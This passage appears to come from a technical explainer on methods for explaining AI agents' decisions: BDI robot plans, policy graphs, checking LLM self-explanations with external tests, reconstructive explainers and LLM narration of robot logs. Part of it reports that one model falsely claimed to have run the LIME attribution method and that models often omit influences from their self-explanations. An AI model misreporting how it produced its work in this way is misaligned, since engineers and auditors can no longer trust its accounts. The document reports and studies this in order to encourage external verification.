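| When the agent changes | The explainer can go out of date without anyone noticing | Reports from live records stay current, but stored justifications may not; a new language model may explain itself differently |

A separate explainer isn't necessarily independent of the agent it explains. If a robot's clock is wrong, its own account of a turn will give the wrong time, and so will an external program that reads the robot's log. A street camera would reveal the error. An auditor who wants independent evidence should ask where an explainer's data came from, as well as who built it.

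Changes to the agent cause more trouble for explainers that rely on past behaviour. If an engineer raises the robot's charging threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, a BDI robot that reads the threshold from its current plan will report the new figure at once. A policy graph, however, might contain 100 earlier trips on which the robot reached the junction with 25 per cent charge and went straight on. If the robot then turns right on all 20 trips made with the new threshold, right turns account for only 20 of the 120 trips. The graph therefore gives the probability of a right turn as about 17 per cent, although the robot now always turns right at that charge. The engineer can start a new graph after each change, but it will contain much less data. An outside auditor may not even know that the company has changed anything.

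Design cost is harder to compare because the two approaches often put it on different people. The developers of a BDI robot write its plans and conditions, and every later user benefits. With an opaque robot, each auditor or customer who wants an explanation may have to pay for an external explainer or go without. A language model seems to avoid this cost, but somebody still has to test its explanations before relying on them.

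### Four decisions

An engineer debugging a BDI robot should start with the robot's own account, which is quick and shows which plan the robot adopted and which conditions held. The engineer should name the action they expected, to exclude irrelevant reasons. If they ask only "Why did it turn right?", the rules in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* find every alternative the robot could have started with and keep any reason relevant to at least one of them. The answer will be longer, but it won't omit a reason just because the software guessed the wrong alternative.

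If the account looks sensible but the behaviour was wrong, the engineer should turn to evidence from outside the plans. The fault may be in a sensor, a motor or the collision-avoidance routine, and the robot's goals would not reveal it. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) presents a language-model tool for robots that run on the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework. The tool reads log messages alongside data from cameras and other sensors, and looks for links between sensor anomalies and system failures. Two faults in the same log may be unrelated, so the engineer should treat such a link as a suggestion for what to test next.

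Someone auditing a closed driving system has to rely mainly on external methods. Recordings of ordinary drives can show what the car tends to do, and a policy graph can summarise them. To find causes, the auditor should ask the company to run chosen scenarios on the real driving software in a simulator, for example the same scene with and without a parked van. The company can do this without handing over its weights. If the auditor tests their own model of the car instead, the results will explain that model rather than the real software.

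To investigate a particular crash, the auditor needs the car's logs first, because a simulated rerun won't reproduce a false sensor reading unless someone knows to include it. The car may also display its own explanation, such as a dashboard message that it slowed for a pedestrian, which the auditor can test by removing the pedestrian from the simulation. If the company withholds its design documents, the audit report should leave open why the car takes one risk rather than another. The report should also name the software version, since the findings may not apply after an update.

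Someone using a language-model assistant usually has only the assistant's account and any sources it links to. It makes sense to use that account to find evidence, and to ask for it before the assistant acts. For example, a traveller could ask a booking agent where it says a room is refundable, then check the hotel's terms before paying. If the traveller asks afterwards why the agent chose the room, the answer may be pleasant without helping them get a refund. Southwick suggested a good standard in 1991, that an explanation is effective if it enables the user to act on a system's conclusion or refute it. Southwick also warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to dispute it.

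For a cheap booking, checking one source is probably enough. If a mistake would be serious, the user can also have another model explain the records, and check any claim where the two explanations differ.

A team that can still choose its agent's architecture should first list the questions that customers, engineers and investigators will ask, then make the parts needed to answer them explicit. For the delivery robot, this probably means explicit goals and priorities, with a neural network to recognise vans and kerbs. Writing a symbolic rule for every pattern of pixels would be very hard, but a few rules about when to recharge are easy to write and cover many of the likely questions.

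If the robot has to learn its policy, the team should try a readable policy before accepting an opaque one, and split the reward into parts if the readable policy performs too badly. In either case, it should log the inputs to each decision and keep a way to rerun old versions, both of which are easy to plan for at the start.

### Checking the agent's own account from outside

Asking a language model for its reasons takes little computation, but the answers are unreliable. Testing every part of its input is a reliable alternative that takes much more computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called Ellmer, which uses the model's own account to decide what an external explainer should test.

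Their task is to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a "Nikon D850" and a "Nikon D750" are for the same camera. Ellmer works as follows:

1. Ask the model for its answer and for a score showing how much each feature of the records mattered. Do this with three differently designed prompts, because the model's rankings often change with the prompt.
2. Shortlist the features that appear most often among the top scores. If their scores add up to too little, lengthen the shortlist.
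3. Give the shortlist to an external method, which changes those features and reruns the model to see whether its answer changes.
4. Build the explanation from the results of the reruns.

The researchers tested this on ten datasets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. To score a ranking of features, they removed the top-ranked ones and measured how well the model could still match the records. A low score is good, because it means that the ranking found features the model needed. They also checked whether each suggested edit to a record really changed the model's answer. These are the results for whole fields, such as a product's name or price:

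| | Model's own explanation | External methods | Ellmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the ranking (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Suggested edits that changed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| Tokens used | Fewest | Most | In between |

Ellmer nearly matched the external methods with much less computation. The reduction is up to a factor of ten according to the paper's abstract, but between ten and a hundred according to its results section. The external methods' advantage on edits comes partly from how they work, since they rerun the model until an edit changes its answer. This is also a good practical reason to use them, because the user gets an edit that has already been shown to work.

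With two of the three prompts, Claude's own rankings were much less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones, whereas the external methods and Ellmer each did about as well on wrong answers as on right ones. This matters for debugging, because engineers mostly ask for explanations when something has gone wrong.

The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied, falsely, that it had run the attribution method LIME, although several of its replies described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rough comparison of the fields and made clear that it had not run the full algorithm. Engineers should therefore check a model's claims about how it produced an explanation as carefully as the explanation itself.

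Ellmer has not been shown to work on agents that take many steps, but it could greatly reduce the number of reruns needed to explain them. Suppose the delivery robot's prompt has 40 parts. Removing each part and each pair of parts would take 40 + 780 = 820 reruns. With a shortlist of five parts, it would take 5 + 10 = 15.

The combined approach can miss causes because the external explainer tests only those on the model's shortlist. Models often omit hints that influenced them, and asking three times won't help if they omit the same hint each time. One quick safeguard is to remove all 35 unlisted parts at once. If the robot no longer turns right, the shortlist is probably incomplete, although removing so much text may simply have confused the model.

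### Running an explanatory model beside the agent

An explainer can also have its own model of the agent, separate from whatever makes the decisions. The idea goes back to expert systems, programs that solved problems using knowledge collected from human specialists. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that the explanations from these systems suited the engineers who maintained them better than the people who used them, because the explanations were little more than traces of the detailed steps. They proposed having a separate problem-solving process reconstruct an explanation instead.

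Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning a system followed from the line of explanation it gives a user. Human experts often cannot remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom to use other knowledge may be partly why human explanations are so good. MYCIN's tetracycline rule shows why a system needs such knowledge too, since a doctor would want the reason for the rule and the rule base did not include it.

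Reconstruction can also replace a complicated method with a simpler one that reaches the same answer. Wick reports a 1993 workshop's conclusion that, for some users, this would let a system answer "why not?" questions without access to the method it had used. Developers would then have less reason to choose a method that users can follow.

That is fine for a student who wants to know why an answer is correct, but dangerous for an engineer looking for a fault, because a good argument for the robot's turn could hide a bad reason for it. The explainer should therefore mark which statements come from the agent's records and which it has added. For example, "The battery was at 12 per cent" would come from the log, while "flat batteries leave robots stranded on the pavement" would be added from a manual.

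Reconstruction can also improve the agent. Wick points out that trying to justify a rule the system has learned from experience may reveal exceptions the system had missed. If the delivery robot has learned to avoid Mill Lane, and the only explanation the explainer finds is roadworks that ended in March, the engineer has good reason to retrain the robot.

Miller proposes a similar "model of self" for modern AI. This more abstract, symbolic model would sit alongside the decision-making algorithm and record events such as when the system detects a property or makes a classification. It would exist only for explanation and might only approximate that algorithm. Miller would add one even to a decision tree, since a model that people can read is not necessarily organised to answer their questions. Explaining how the agent learned something would require another part that describes the learning.

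Beyer and colleagues describe a framework, MAB-EX, that turns this into a loop. Applied to the delivery robot, it would work like this:

1. Monitor the robot's readings, messages and movements.
2. Analyse them for something that needs explaining, such as a turn away from the customer's house.
3. Build an explanation by finding the causes in the explanatory model.
4. Explain the turn to the customer in suitable terms.

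*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a formal version of the last two steps. The explainer and the person each have a model of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs about the current situation. An explanation is information that, once added to the person's beliefs, lets them account for what they saw. If the customer knows that robots recharge when their batteries are low, "the battery is low" is enough, but a customer who doesn't know this would also need the rule.

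This definition ensures that the explanation makes sense to the customer, but whether it is true depends on the explainer's model. If that model contains the rule "low battery, go to charger" but the robot actually goes at set times, the customer will get a clear but false answer. The model can also stop matching the agent after an update.

A team can partly guard against this by making the explanatory model predict each action before the robot takes it. If the model predicts that the robot will go straight but the robot turns right, the explainer should report that it cannot account for the turn, and the team should investigate. A model that predicts every turn correctly may still be wrong about why the robot turns, so it also needs intervention tests.

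### Replacing the original with a readable copy

A surrogate that performs well enough can replace the agent it imitates. The team first trains a decision tree on the choices of the agent's neural network, or builds a policy graph that can select actions. They then test the surrogate in a simulator, on whole trips that were not used to build it, and fix any faults. Next, the surrogate runs on the real robot without controlling it, while software logs each time its choice differs from the network's. If the differences are harmless, the team lets the surrogate control the robot.

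Once the copy makes the decisions instead of the network, it no longer needs to match the network's reasons. Software can also check a small decision tree more easily than a network, so the team may be able to prove that the copy avoids certain faults.

The copy may perform worse than the network, particularly in rare situations, where it has few examples to learn from. It may also inherit the network's mistakes, though these should be easier to find. The engineer also cannot use it to explain what the old robot did. If a customer complains about a turn the robot made last month, when the network was still in control, the engineer has to go back to the old network and its logs.

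Using the tree for ordinary trips and the network for difficult ones would preserve performance, but the opaque policy would then control the actions that people are most likely to ask about. The robot should at least record which policy controlled each turn, so that nobody uses the tree to explain one of the network's decisions.

### Having an outside program narrate the agent's records

Accurate records from inside an agent can still be very hard to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write up such records. They recorded 18 runs of a task in which a robot arm and a person worked together to inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives.

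The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the properties of each run: how long it took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure.
2. Store these as facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. Logical rules then work out which runs were faster or cheaper, and which were typical.
3. Retrieve the facts on which two runs differ, at one of three levels of detail.
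4. Have a language model rewrite them in shorter and simpler language without changing the meaning.

The researchers did this for all 153 pairs of runs, using gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for a single graphics card:

| Level of detail | Average words, before → after | Reading ease, before → after (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 |
| Medium | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 |
| High | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 |

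The benefit is large for long records but slight for those that were already short. When the researchers asked for an even shorter version, the two longer kinds fell to about 60 words.

It is less certain whether the rewritten versions are true. The researchers compared each one with the original by counting shared words, and the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87. But "run 3 was faster than run 7" and "run 7 was faster than run 3" contain the same words, so a narrative that reversed the comparison could score just as well. The study also had no human readers. A team using this method could use ordinary code to check every number and comparison in the narrative against the stored facts, and reject any narrative that does not match.

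Even a perfect narrator can only repeat what the records contain. When people rated the trace narratives made by Vineis and colleagues, accuracy to the structured report correlated only weakly (0.23 to 0.40) with the ratings for the narratives' other qualities. One reason is that a narrative can accurately repeat a flawed report. The method is therefore safest with an agent whose records contain the reasons it acted on. A BDI robot's active goal and plan conditions are such reasons if they controlled the turn. With a language-model robot, the narrator may only make an unreliable explanation easier to read.
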